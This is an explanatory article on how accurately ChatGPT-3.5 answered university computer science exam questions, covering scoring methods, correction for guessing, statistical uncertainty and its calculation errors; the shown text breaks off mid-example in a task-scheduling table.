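# Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 on undergraduate computer science exam questions: where calculation, detailed answers and reasoning fail

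## ChatGPT-3.5 and the kinds of exam question it was given

ChatGPT-3.5 is the usual name for the free version of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course*, Deshpande and Szefer (2023) describe an informal vote in their Yale class in January 2023, in which roughly three quarters of the students said they had already used it. In 2023 and 2024, several university teachers gave the chatbot their own computing exams and marked its answers. It passed many of the exams but did badly on questions that needed an exact calculation, specific detail, or a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

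OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by further training a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its main training early that year. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that this last stage had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and warned of plausible-sounding but wrong answers. The trainers also tended to prefer longer answers, which made the chatbot wordy. This makes marking exam scripts awkward, because weak students' answers usually lack length and fluency.

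GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023 for paying subscribers. Both models were offered under the name ChatGPT for more than a year, so "ChatGPT" in a paper from that period can mean either. *ChatGPT in the Classroom* (Joshi, Ataullah and colleagues, 2023) describes ChatGPT as a GPT-3.5 system and mentions in a footnote that the paid version uses GPT-4. It is fairly safe to infer that they tested the free version. Programmers could also send questions to OpenAI's models through a software interface (an API). Deshpande and Szefer did this, and their students used the website. The scripts called text-davinci-003, which VentureBeat (2022) reported as part of the "GPT-3.5 series" but which was not the same model as the chatbot.

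Free accounts gained limited access to a newer model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Digital Trends reported that users who hit the limit went back to GPT-3.5. On 18 July 2024, a small model, GPT-4o mini, replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT for free users, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024).

Current models are far more capable than ChatGPT-3.5. By June 2025 a paid ChatGPT model could run Python programs and reason about images, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Since August 2026 free users have had a button that makes the model reason for longer on hard questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Moon reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI began giving every user GPT-6 in October 2026. The 2023 exam results therefore describe a system that students no longer get when they open ChatGPT.

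### One token at a time

A language model produces its answer in tokens, units of text that are often a piece of a word or number. A thousand tokens come to about 750 English words. Starting from the question, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one. The model does not go back to correct earlier tokens, though a later sentence may contradict them.

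The draw is random. For each candidate token *i* the model computes a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the top candidate, and a high T spreads it out.

ChatGPT wrongly answered a true-or-false question from Joshi and colleagues' collection about breadth-first search, which explores a network of nodes and arrows outwards from a starting node. The statement to judge was that if the search, while processing one node, finds an arrow to a node it has already processed, the network must contain a directed cycle, a route along the arrows that returns to where it began. The statement is false. If the arrows run from *s* to *a*, from *s* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, the search can process *a* before *b* and then find the arrow from *b*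 to *a*, although the network has no cycle.

In an invented example, the correct answer is "False", but at T = 1 the model gives the opening token "True" a probability of 0.7 and "False" 0.3. In ten attempts, about three answers will open correctly. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and as T approaches zero the model gives the wrong answer every time. A low temperature therefore makes the model repeatable without making it more accurate. A second effect matters more for written answers. If the model generates "True" first, its justification continues from that word and is likely to argue for the wrong verdict.

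OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user repeated a prompt or slightly reworded it. To account for this, Deshpande and Szefer set the temperature (T) to 1 in their scripts, generated three complete sets of answers and averaged the marks. Joshi and colleagues gave ChatGPT one question at a time and saved its answer, so each of their verdicts is based on one answer.

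The Yale scripts also capped each answer at 256 tokens, or about 190 words. The model did not shorten its answers to fit, so longer ones were cut off, sometimes in mid-sentence. This affected truth tables, which list the output of a logic circuit for every combination of inputs. A table for five inputs needs 32 rows, which exceeds the cap at even ten tokens a row. Some of the marks lost on truth tables were therefore due more to the cap than to gaps in the model's knowledge of logic.

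Context also affected the answers. On the website, earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation and influenced the model's predictions, whereas each API call began without them. ChatGPT handled the term "bubble pushing", a textbook trick for simplifying logic diagrams, better when the conversation already included a series of circuit questions. Through the API, it could explain the term as a form of market manipulation or a software engineering method.

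The tested versions of ChatGPT had no calculator and could not run code. When an answer needed the product of two numbers, ChatGPT predicted the digits the same way it predicted the words around them. It wrote programs in exam answers without being able to test them, and when a question asked what a given program prints, it predicted the output.

They also handled only text, as both input and output. How much this excluded depends on the course. At Yale the weekly quizzes were entirely textual, but figures appeared in the question or the expected answer for 42% of the first homework assignment, 68% of the second and 73% of the third. Through the API, the model sometimes produced diagrams made of keyboard characters, which were mostly unreadable, or links to images, many of which were dead. GPT-6, by contrast, can include graphics and charts in its answers, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI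 Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* (2026).

### What a computing exam asks

Computing exams mix more kinds of question than most exams do. In the examples below, the true/false question, a shortened version of the one above, and the code-reading question come from Joshi and colleagues. The other examples are invented.

| Type | Example | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
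| True/false | If breadth-first search finds an arrow to a node it has already processed, the network contains a directed cycle. | "False", and a reason if the paper asks for one |
| Single choice | Which has the best worst-case running time: bubble sort, insertion sort, merge sort or quicksort? | One option (merge sort) |
| Multiple select | Tick every algorithm that, in its standard form, keeps equal items in their original order: merge sort, heapsort, insertion sort, quicksort. | Exactly the right set (merge sort and insertion sort) |
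| Numerical | A disk turns 7,200 times a minute. What is its average rotational delay? | The exact figure (4.17 milliseconds) |
| Short answer | What is a deadlock? | A correct definition in a sentence or two |
| Long answer | Explain what an operating system does when a program touches a page that is not in memory. | Every step, in order |
| Design | Design the database tables for a library that lends books to members. | A workable scheme, of which there are several |
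| Writing code | Write a function that reverses a linked list. | Code that works on all inputs, including an empty list |
| Reading code | x starts at 3 and y at 7. For each of three pixels, add y to x, add 1 to x, then set y to 1. What is x at the end? | The exact value (15) |
| Drawing | Draw the binary search tree that results from inserting 8, 3, 10, 1 and 6 in that order. | The right shape, with every node in place |

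The question types differ in how much credit a near miss earns and how often a guess is right. Someone who guesses blindly will, on average, get half of true/false questions right and a quarter of single-choice questions with four options. On a multiple-select question with four options, the chance is about 1 in 15, because there are 15 ways to tick at least one box. Guessing does not help with a question that asks for a working linked-list function.

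Joshi and colleagues assembled 645 questions. They took some from past MIT, Stanford and Berkeley papers in algorithms, operating systems, databases and machine learning. They added 100 questions from GATE, the Indian entrance exam for postgraduate engineering, and 118 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews. By type, 174 questions were single choice or multiple select, 151 short or long answer, 144 code writing, 86 numerical, 65 true/false and 25 design. Combining single choice with multiple select is unfortunate because the odds of guessing correctly differ so much between the two. The count has no separate categories for reading code or drawing, although the example above shows that the set included code-reading questions.

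### Accuracy and marks

Joshi and colleagues compared each response with the published solution and graded it correct, partially correct or incorrect. They report accuracy as the share of questions answered fully correctly, so a partially correct answer counts the same as an incorrect one.

Outside multiple choice, examiners seldom mark an answer as simply right or wrong. They split a ten-mark question into steps and give marks for each, so a candidate who picks the right formula but slips in the arithmetic keeps most of the marks. The code-reading question in the table explicitly invited candidates to show their working for partial credit. Even in multiple choice, right-or-wrong marking can miss partly correct work. In most of the multiple-select questions that ChatGPT got wrong, Joshi and colleagues found a correct explanation followed by the wrong option. A human marker who read the explanation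 might well have given it some credit, but a machine that reads only the ticked boxes would not.

Consider an invented script of five questions.

| Question | Available | Earned | Why | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define deadlock | 10 | 10 | Nothing missing | Yes |
| Calculate a disk's access time | 20 | 12 | Right method, arithmetic slip | No |
| Explain how the system loads a missing page | 25 | 17 | Leaves out one step | No |
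| Write code to reverse a linked list | 25 | 16 | Crashes on an empty list | No |
| Draw a search tree | 20 | 0 | No drawing | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | | **1 of 5** |

This script has an accuracy of 20% but earns 55 marks out of 100, a comfortable pass at the many British universities where the undergraduate pass mark is 40. The same system could therefore seem weak or competent depending on which figure is reported.

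In Joshi and colleagues' data, ChatGPT got 59 of 101 operating systems questions fully right and 17 partly right, for an accuracy of 58%. With half marks for each partly right answer, it would score 67%. The gap is wider for one batch of 48 LeetCode problems, where 26 solutions were correct and the other 22 were partially correct. Accuracy on that batch was 54%, but the score with half marks would be 77%. Half marks is a guess, and an examiner might give those 22 programs much more or much less.

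Some exams use negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing and can lower ChatGPT's score. With *k* options, a deduction of 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. For four options, the deduction is a third of a mark, since a one-in-four chance of gaining 1 mark balances a three-in-four chance of losing ⅓. ChatGPT got 49 of the 100 GATE questions right. If all of them had offered four options under this rule, the 51 wrong answers would have reduced its score by 17 marks to 32. Students can avoid deductions by leaving doubtful questions blank, but a chatbot that nearly always produces an answer receives the full penalty unless its user knows enough to hold some answers back.

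The weight of each question also affects the overall score. In the Yale course, the six quizzes were worth 3 points each and the three homework assignments 25 each. The answers that students obtained from ChatGPT averaged about 17 of the 18 quiz points and about 12 of the 75 homework points, where many questions involved figures. ChatGPT therefore did very well on six of the nine pieces of work but earned only 31% of the total raw points.

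## Overall accuracy, and why studies report different scores

Published scores for ChatGPT-3.5 on university computing exams range from about half to about four fifths of the marks. Much of that gap comes from which questions the researchers chose and how they counted the answers.

### Five sets of scores

In the largest test, by Joshi and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 367 of 645 questions fully correctly (56.9% accuracy) and another 72 partly correctly. The researchers marked the answers themselves and knew that ChatGPT had written them. Accuracy was 70.1% in data structures and algorithms, 58.4% in operating systems, 51.4% in machine learning and 33.4% in databases. It varied about as much by question type as by subject.

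| Question type | Questions | Fully correct | Partly correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 25 | 19 | 2 | 76.0% |
| True/false | 65 | 49 | 5 | 75.4% |
| Short or long answer | 151 | 88 | 13 | 58.3% |
| Writing code, without LeetCode | 26 | 14 | 6 | 53.8% |
| Single choice or multiple select | 174 | 72 | 3 | 41.3% |
| Numerical | 86 | 34 | 21 | 39.5% |

The code-writing row leaves out the 118 LeetCode problems, on which ChatGPT did much better. Including them would raise the score to 105 of 144, or 73%. The row for single choice and multiple select includes all 100 GATE questions, although some were fill-in-the-blank questions without options.

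Question type does not explain ChatGPT's poor result in databases. On short and long written answers, it got 27 of 32 right in operating systems and 30 of 38 in machine learning, but only 16 of 53 in databases. All the database questions came from Stanford term papers of 2020 and 2021, so the low score may be due as much to how one course writes its exams as to the subject.

In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) used a single real exam and took much more care over the marking. About 200 students at the University of Tübingen took the exam, on algorithms and data structures, in February 2023. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT in 19 conversations, asking for short, precise answers without trying to improve them. ChatGPT could receive every question because even the figures were available as LaTeX code, a text format for typesetting.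 The researchers copied its answers by hand onto an exam paper, which they put among the student scripts. Ten teaching assistants marked the scripts in one room on one day, each taking one exercise, and none appeared to notice the extra script.

ChatGPT earned 20.5 points out of 40. The pass mark was 20, and the students averaged about 24. One marking assistant overlooked a partial mistake that should have lost half a point, which would have left ChatGPT exactly on the pass mark. ChatGPT earned all four points on a dynamic programming exercise that the students tended to struggle with. Dynamic programming builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. ChatGPT lost many of its points on exercises that required working through standard algorithms by hand.

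According to the exam's cover sheet, only a candidate's best nine of the ten exercises counted. Each was worth four points, so the maximum score was 36. ChatGPT's worst exercise had earned zero, so dropping it left the total at 20.5 points. That is 51% of the nominal 40 points but 57% of the 36 available.

Krüger and Gref (2023) reported a far higher score in *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*. ChatGPT-3.5 earned on average 79.9% of the marks in ten modules at Niederrhein University of Applied Sciences in Krefeld, and passed nine of them. Krüger and Gref ran their tests between May and July 2023, asking each question once and keeping the first answer. They marked the written exams by the professors' own schemes, and compiled and ran any code. Two of the ten exams were orals, which they simulated with questions from a questionnaire. The pass mark was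 50% in seven modules and 33% in the other three, but ChatGPT scored at least 78% in those three, so the lower pass mark did not change how many it passed. The one module it failed, real-time systems, consisted largely of calculations.

| Module | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data science (simulated oral) | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Web engineering | 98.3% | not tested |
| Interactive systems | 96.7% | not tested |
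| Numerical analysis (simulated oral) | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Operating systems | 82.4% | not tested |
| Distributed systems | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Software engineering | 78.1% | 82.9% |
| Object-oriented development | 75.0% | not tested |
| Data network management | 51.9% | 65.4% |
| Real-time systems | 29.4% | 33.8% |
| **Mean of the scores listed** | **77.9%** | **77.8%** |
| **Mean of the six modules both took** | **71.2%** | **77.8%** |

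The published averages do not match these scores. The ten results for ChatGPT-3.5 average 77.9%, two points below the published figure. GPT-4's six results average 77.8%, but Krüger and Gref report 80.2%. Weighting the modules by their credit points widens the gap for ChatGPT-3.5, lowering its average to 77.3%. The cause is unclear, though the discrepancy is too small to change the general picture.

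The nearly equal scores of the two models, 79.9% and 80.2%, are more misleading, because GPT-4 did not take four modules in which ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 88%. On the six modules that both took, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged about 71% and GPT-4 about 78%.

For his bachelor's thesis, *How well does GPT-3.5 perform on course assignments from the TU Delft*, Segers (2023) collected 349 multiple-choice and 215 open questions from six courses. He reports scores for each course but no overall score. ChatGPT scored 55% in computer organisation and 69% on the software engineering exams. On multiple-choice exams in object-oriented programming it scored 61%, compared with a student average of 64% in 2020–21. On the theory of software testing it scored 82% on multiple-choice questions and 71% on open questions. Its best grade was 7.9 out of 10, in operating systems. There were too few questions from the sixth course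 to draw a conclusion.

In *Analysis of ChatGPT Performance in Computer Engineering Exams*, Rodriguez-Echeverria, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024) tested the release of 15 December 2022, the earliest in this group. They collected exams from 15 software engineering subjects at a Spanish university and put the questions to ChatGPT in Spanish. It answered 129 of 230 correctly, or 56%. They then sent the completed exams to the subjects' teachers for grading without mentioning ChatGPT. They report that ChatGPT passed 8 of 15 exams, but their table of grades covers 16 exam papers from 13 subjects, because two subjects returned no grade and three had two papers each. Eight of the 16 reached the pass mark of 5 out of 10.

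| Study | Headline score | What the score counts | Who marked | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 56.9% | Questions fully correct | The researchers | One |
| Bordt and von Luxburg | 51% | Marks | Ten assistants, blind | One |
| Krüger and Gref | 79.9% | Marks, averaged over modules | The researchers | One |
| Segers | 55% to 82% by course | Mostly questions correct | The student author | One, then a retry if wrong |
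| Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues | 56% | Questions correct | Course teachers, not told of ChatGPT | One, then 100 more for most multiple-choice questions |

### How the questions and the marking moved the scores

ChatGPT's score on the Tübingen exam depends heavily on which questions are counted. Newton and Xiromeriti (2024), in *ChatGPT performance on multiple choice question examinations in higher education*, reviewed 53 studies and counted only multiple-choice questions. They list the Tübingen exam as eight questions with a score of 75%. These eight questions are the items of a single exercise, and ChatGPT got six of them right. Another publication reports a score of 51% for the same script with the same marks.

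A module's title doesn't reliably show what its exam demands. Numerical analysis is a course about computation, yet ChatGPT scored 90% in it at Krefeld because the simulated oral consisted mainly of comprehension questions and required hardly any calculation. Without the two simulated orals, the Krefeld average falls from 77.9% to 73.8%. In the collection that Joshi and colleagues assembled, the LeetCode problems raise overall accuracy, which drops from 56.9% to 52.4% without them.

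The mix of exams also depended on which professors agreed to take part. Krüger and Gref obtained exams from ten modules, none of them in the first semester, so the average for a whole degree might be higher or lower than theirs.

Studies also differed in how they handled questions with images. Krüger and Gref converted some of them to text and dropped others, then adjusted the totals. If a chatbot earns 60 of 80 marks on an exam's text questions and a drawing is worth another 20, its score is 75% when the drawing is dropped but 60% when it gets zero, as an examiner would give it. Segers used only text questions, which has a similar effect. The Tübingen test avoided this by keeping every figure, but ChatGPT received the drawing code instead of the picture students saw, which may have made those questions harder. Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues described diagrams in words but drew no conclusions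 from those results because they could not be sure their descriptions were the best possible.

Partial credit explains only part of the difference between the scores. Giving half a mark for each partly correct answer in Joshi and colleagues' data would raise the overall score from 56.9% to 62.5%, still far below the Krefeld figure. The effect is larger on numerical questions, where 21 of the 86 answers were partly correct and half marks would raise the score from 39.5% to 52%.

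In the Spanish results, the two ways of counting differ in the opposite direction, with ChatGPT answering 56% of the questions correctly but averaging only 4.5 out of 10 across its 16 grades. About two thirds of the questions were multiple-choice, and ChatGPT did better on these (58% correct) than on problems (below 50%). Problems probably carried more marks each, so failing them lowered the grades more than the percentage of correct answers.

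Who marked the answers may also have affected the scores. Bordt and von Luxburg argue for blind marking because ChatGPT produces strange answers that are open to interpretation. A marker who knows the source could be generous to a fluent answer or go looking for mistakes. In Tübingen and in Spain, the markers did not know that ChatGPT had written the scripts, and these two studies report the lowest shares of marks, 51% and about 45%. This is some evidence, though weak, that blind marking lowers scores, because the exams also differed. Open questions were difficult to mark for Segers, a student of the programme, who judged the answers from what he had learned on the courses and checked them against the internet and with fellow students.

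Segers also told ChatGPT when it was wrong and let it try again. On these second attempts, it got 52% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. Counting second attempts at that rate would raise a score of 61% to 81%, but a student in an exam isn't told which answers are wrong. In one test, Segers told ChatGPT that a correct answer was wrong, and it switched to an incorrect one.

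Counts of passed exams are even less comparable, because pass marks differ. A score of 54% passes at a German university with a 50% threshold but fails a medical licensing exam. In the studies reviewed by Newton and Xiromeriti, free versions of ChatGPT answered 53.6% of 48,596 multiple-choice questions correctly, close to the accuracy in the data of Joshi and colleagues and in Spain, but passed only 13 of 64 exams. Most of the exams in the review were medical, many had pass marks of 60% or more, and only three were in computer science.

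Some of the difference between the Spanish and Krefeld scores may come from updates to ChatGPT. Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues note that OpenAI released a version with improved mathematics on 30 January 2023, after the version they tested and before the Tübingen and Krefeld tests. None of the five studies isolated the effect of such updates.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing pays better on some question types than on others. Chance-corrected accuracy puts them all on one scale, on which blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. For accuracy *a* on questions with *k* options, it is

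(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The numerator is the margin over guessing, and the denominator is the largest possible margin. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of reasoning in microeconomics, makes the same correction through negative marking, deducting 1/(k − 1) for each wrong answer.

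For the 65 true/false questions of Joshi and colleagues, *a* is 0.754 and *k* is 2:

(0.754 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.508, or about 51%.

If ChatGPT could reliably answer 33 of the 65 questions (51%) and had a 50% chance of guessing each of the other 32 correctly, it would get about 16 of those right by luck. Its total would then be 49, which is the number it actually got.

Correcting for guessing changes the ranking of question types. Before the correction, ChatGPT seems clearly better at true/false questions (75.4%) than at written answers (58.3%). Afterwards, its true/false score falls to 51%, while its written score stays near 58% because guessing earns almost nothing on written questions. The correction assumes that half of guesses are right, which is too harsh for some of the true/false questions in operating systems, because they also asked for a justification. But without any of the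 20 operating systems questions, ChatGPT got 34 of 45 true/false questions right, which also corrects to 51%.

If all 174 questions in the row for single choice and multiple select had offered four options with one right answer, the calculation would be

(0.413 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.217, or about 22%.

This figure is probably too low, because many of the questions were not of that kind. If the whole row had been multiple-select questions with four options, where a random guess is right about one time in 15, the corrected accuracy would be 37%. The fill-in-the-blank GATE questions would raise it further. Without separate counts for each question type, we can only place the corrected accuracy between 22% and about 40%.

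The chance level also depends on the marking rule. In *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machines, a multiple-select answer earns credit for each option that the model classifies correctly. Guessing therefore averages 50%, so a model that scores 50% does no better than chance. On single-choice questions with four options, guessing averages 25%, so a score of 50% is well above chance.

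In the Tübingen exercise with eight questions, five questions had two options and three had four, so a guesser would expect 5 × ½ + 3 × ¼ = 3.25 right answers. ChatGPT got six, which is 2.75 above guessing out of a possible 4.75, or 58%. Bordt and von Luxburg likewise found that, after correction for guessing, ChatGPT did about as well on all the exam's multiple-choice questions as on the exam as a whole.

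Correcting for guessing can reduce a low score to zero or below. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that two small models, Mathstral and LLaMA, scored 22% and 31% on multiple choice, neither significantly better than guessing. On four-option Delft questions about long programs, ChatGPT got 17% right, which is −11% after correction. The formula assumes even guessing among the options, which language models don't do. They can repeatedly choose a tempting wrong option and score below chance.

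### How much a small set of questions can tell

ChatGPT got 34 of 86 numerical questions right. A different 86 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. For accuracy *a* on *n* questions it is

√( a(1 − a) / n ) = √( 0.395 × 0.605 / 86 ) = 0.053

The score of 39.5% is less precise than its decimal place suggests, because it comes from only 86 questions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points, to either side, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 30% to 50%.

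ChatGPT scored 19 points lower on numerical questions than on written answers, with an interval of about 6 to 32 points, so its weakness in calculation is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The same is true of the gap between databases (24% to 42%) and data structures and algorithms (61% to 79%). The scores for numerical questions (39.5%) and the multiple-choice group (41.3%) are too close to tell apart. The finding that ChatGPT was best at design questions is weakly supported, because there were only 25 of them and the interval runs from about 60% to over 90%.

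These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because the formula assumes that questions are independent. Exam questions often come in groups that share a scenario, and one misunderstanding can spoil the answers to a whole group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, and advises researchers to publish standard errors alongside scores. No such formula accounts for marking errors or the effect of rewording the prompt.

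Scores at Krefeld varied so much between modules that ten modules give only a rough estimate of the average. Treating them as a random sample from a larger curriculum gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 94%. The two-point discrepancy in the published average is negligible compared with the width of that interval.

When two models take the same exam, it is better to compare them item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also recommends, because hard items lower both scores and so drop out of the difference. The published Krefeld results allow this comparison only by module. GPT-4 scored 17, 13.5, 5, 4.8 and 4.4 points higher in five of the six shared modules and 5 points lower in data science. Its mean lead was 6.6 points, with an interval from about 1.5 points behind to 15 points ahead. These results favour GPT-4 but are not enough on their own to show that it is more accurate.

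A score from a single exam can be misleading. In Spain, ChatGPT took two introductory programming exams, each with eight multiple-choice questions and a problem. It got four of the multiple-choice questions right on one exam and all eight on the other, and its overall grades were 3.9 and 7.9. Distributing 12 correct answers at random among the 16 questions would produce a split of four and eight about 8% of the time, so luck is a possible explanation. The exams also differed in content, as six questions on the exam with the lower score asked what happens when a given piece of code runs, compared with one on the other exam.

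### Asking the same question again

ChatGPT's score could change from one day to the next even on identical questions, because the software draws each token at random. Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues measured this by asking 147 of their multiple-choice questions 100 times each, in a new conversation every time, and comparing the most frequent answer with ChatGPT's original answer.

The two sets of answers agreed on 89 questions and differed on 58, or 39.5%. Of those 58, 17 changed from wrong to right, 30 from right to wrong and 11 from one wrong option to another. The researchers report that wrong answers rose from 61 to 71, but their list of changes implies 74. Accuracy therefore fell from 58.5% to about 52% by their total, or about 50% by their list.

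Randomness may not explain all of this, because the repeats also used a different answer format, which could lower accuracy by itself. The original answers came from the ChatGPT website, where the model could explain its reasoning. For the repeats, the researchers used OpenAI's API and told the model to reply with only a letter, which left it no room to work towards an answer.

Simple arithmetic limits how much randomness alone can do. Suppose ChatGPT answers question *i* correctly with probability p_i, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its accuracy over *n* questions is

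√( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ) / n

which can never exceed 1/(2√n), the value when every question is a coin toss. That ceiling is 2 percentage points for 645 questions, 4 points for 147 and 18 points for eight. Rerunning the whole test of Joshi and colleagues would probably have moved their 56.9% by a point or two. On an eight-question paper, a rerun could easily turn a fail into a pass. The same noise affects any single result within a larger study, and Krüger and Gref suggest it as a reason why GPT-4 scored below ChatGPT-3.5 in data science.

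In one Spanish question, a misleading name seems to have caused most of ChatGPT's errors. The question concerned a procedure called *intercambiar*, Spanish for "swap", which was supposed to change only one of its two variables. ChatGPT chose the right option in 24% of the repeats and, in 63%, an option that would have let the procedure change both. When the researchers gave the procedure the meaningless name "foo" and left the program's logic unchanged, ChatGPT chose the right option in 69% of the repeats.

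Scoring only the most frequent answer removes noise, but it also changes what the score measures. With the original name, a student who asked once would have had a 24% chance of getting the right answer, but the most frequent answer is wrong and scores zero. With the new name, the student's chance would be 69%, and the most frequent answer scores full marks. For a teacher who wants to know what a student could get by asking once, the relevant score is the average over many runs.

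Asking the same question repeatedly can also help separate knowledge from luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing correctly among five options ten times in a row at about one in ten million. This assumes that each guess is independent, but a language model may repeat the same guess. On some of the Spanish questions, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts, and it could repeat a lucky right answer just as consistently.

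## Calculation errors

One of the machine learning questions that Joshi and colleagues gave ChatGPT asks for the determinant of a matrix with the rows (22/5, −6/5) and (−6/5, 13/5). For a two-by-two matrix, this is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two:

(22/5 × 13/5) − (−6/5 × −6/5) = 286/25 − 36/25 = 250/25 = 10

ChatGPT answered 322/25, or 12.88. Since 322 is 286 + 36, ChatGPT probably used the right formula and multiplied correctly, then added the second product instead of subtracting it. Joshi and colleagues print only the final answer, so this explanation is an inference.

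ChatGPT makes a numerical error when it chooses the right method and sets it up correctly but gets the wrong result. A reasoning error is a wrong choice of method or a step that does not follow from the one before. Where examiners give partial credit, a numerical error usually loses far fewer marks than a reasoning error.

### Right method, wrong number

Udías, Alonso-Ayuso and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Probability Learning*, counted the two kinds of error separately in ChatGPT's answers to 23 probability exercises from first-year computer engineering exams at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid. Six lecturers had written the exercises and not put them online, so ChatGPT's training data probably did not contain them. Between 13 February and 5 March 2023, one lecturer gave ChatGPT each exercise in Spanish at least three times, on different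 days and with small changes to the prompt.

In 16 exercises, ChatGPT reasoned the same way every time. In the other seven, one run took a different approach, and the researchers kept both versions. This gave 30 answers with 85 parts in total. Five lecturers, who knew the answers came from an AI, marked them out of 10 by the standards they applied to students. At least three lecturers marked each exercise.

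The lecturers found numerical errors in 34 of the 85 parts. In 15 others, ChatGPT reasoned wrongly, misidentified the type of problem or, in one case, wrote something meaningless. It therefore used a sound method in 70 parts and got the numbers wrong in about half of those. This count understates its numerical errors, because the lecturers did not look for them where the reasoning was already wrong. When the researchers rechecked all 30 answers, they found at least one numerical error in 29.

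ChatGPT still beat the student average on 16 of the 23 exercises, counting the worse answer where there were two, and on 18 counting the better one. The marking explains much of this, because the lecturers took off about a quarter of the marks for a wrong number reached by a correct method. At that rate, an answer with a correct method and a numerical error in every part scores 7.5, and the students averaged more than that on only one exercise. In exercise 5, ChatGPT made a numerical error in each of the three parts and still earned 7.67, while the students averaged 6.17.

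The students tended to lose marks in another way. The first exercise asks for the chance of getting at least one matching pair when someone takes eight shoes at random from a wardrobe holding ten pairs. One way to solve it is to work out the chance of getting no pair. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten pairs and 2⁸ ways to take one shoe from each, out of 125,970 ways to take eight shoes from 20:

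1 − (45 × 2⁸) / 125,970 = 1 − 11,520 / 125,970 ≈ 0.909

On this exercise, 40% of the students scored ten and 54% scored zero, for an average of 4.41. One of ChatGPT's two answers used a wrong method and scored zero, while the other used a right method but ended in a wrong number and scored 7.67. A system that usually finds the method but then miscalculates will average more than a class in which half the students don't find it.

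Overall, ChatGPT scored modestly higher than the students. Across the 23 exercises, it averaged 6.0 with its worse answers and 7.1 with its better ones, against the students' 5.6. Like exercise 5, exercise 13 had numerical errors in all three parts, but it earned only 5.31, and the lecturers' marks differed mainly because they disagreed about how heavily to penalize errors. Most of the lecturers thought ChatGPT's explanations were better than those students usually write, which may also have raised its marks.

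A marker who looked only at the final number would have accepted at most 36 of the 85 parts (42%), close to ChatGPT's 39.5% on Joshi and colleagues' numerical questions.

ChatGPT made similar errors in a smaller test outside computing. In *Efficacy and limitations of ChatGPT as a biostatistical problem-solving tool*, Ignjatović and Stevanović (2023) gave it ten problems from a handbook of medical statistics. GPT-3.5 solved five on the first attempt and two more by the third, after the researchers reworded the problems and added details. It miscalculated a standard error, got the means of two groups wrong and failed to add up the number of patients. It also made mistakes beyond arithmetic, such as using a wrong formula for the variation within groups. Ten problems are too few to give a reliable score, but the errors show that ChatGPT could fail at basic arithmetic.

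### When each result feeds the next

At Krefeld, ChatGPT-3.5 easily passed the operating systems exam despite mistakes calculating memory usage, but it failed the real-time systems exam with 29.4%. A real-time system must respond by a deadline, as the controller of a car's brakes does. In this exam, candidates had to calculate computing times and processor loads, then prove by hand that a set of tasks would always finish on time. Each intermediate result in the proof carried its own marks, but candidates often needed one result to calculate the next.

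Krüger and Gref report that ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made serious mistakes near the start of a proof but kept calculating to the end. BingAI, Microsoft's search chatbot, lost track after the third calculation. The working was wrong as well as the results, so the failure was not purely numerical. All three systems also miscalculated a round-robin schedule, in which tasks take turns on the processor, and all three failed the exam. The clearest numerical error was in a question about average execution time, where both GPT models wrote the correct formula, adding the times and dividing by their number, but only GPT-4 got the right result.

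This invented example is much shorter than a real exam question. Three tasks share a processor. Each must finish before its next run is due, and tasks that run more often take priority.

| Task | Running time | Runs every | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| **Total** | | | **0.708** |

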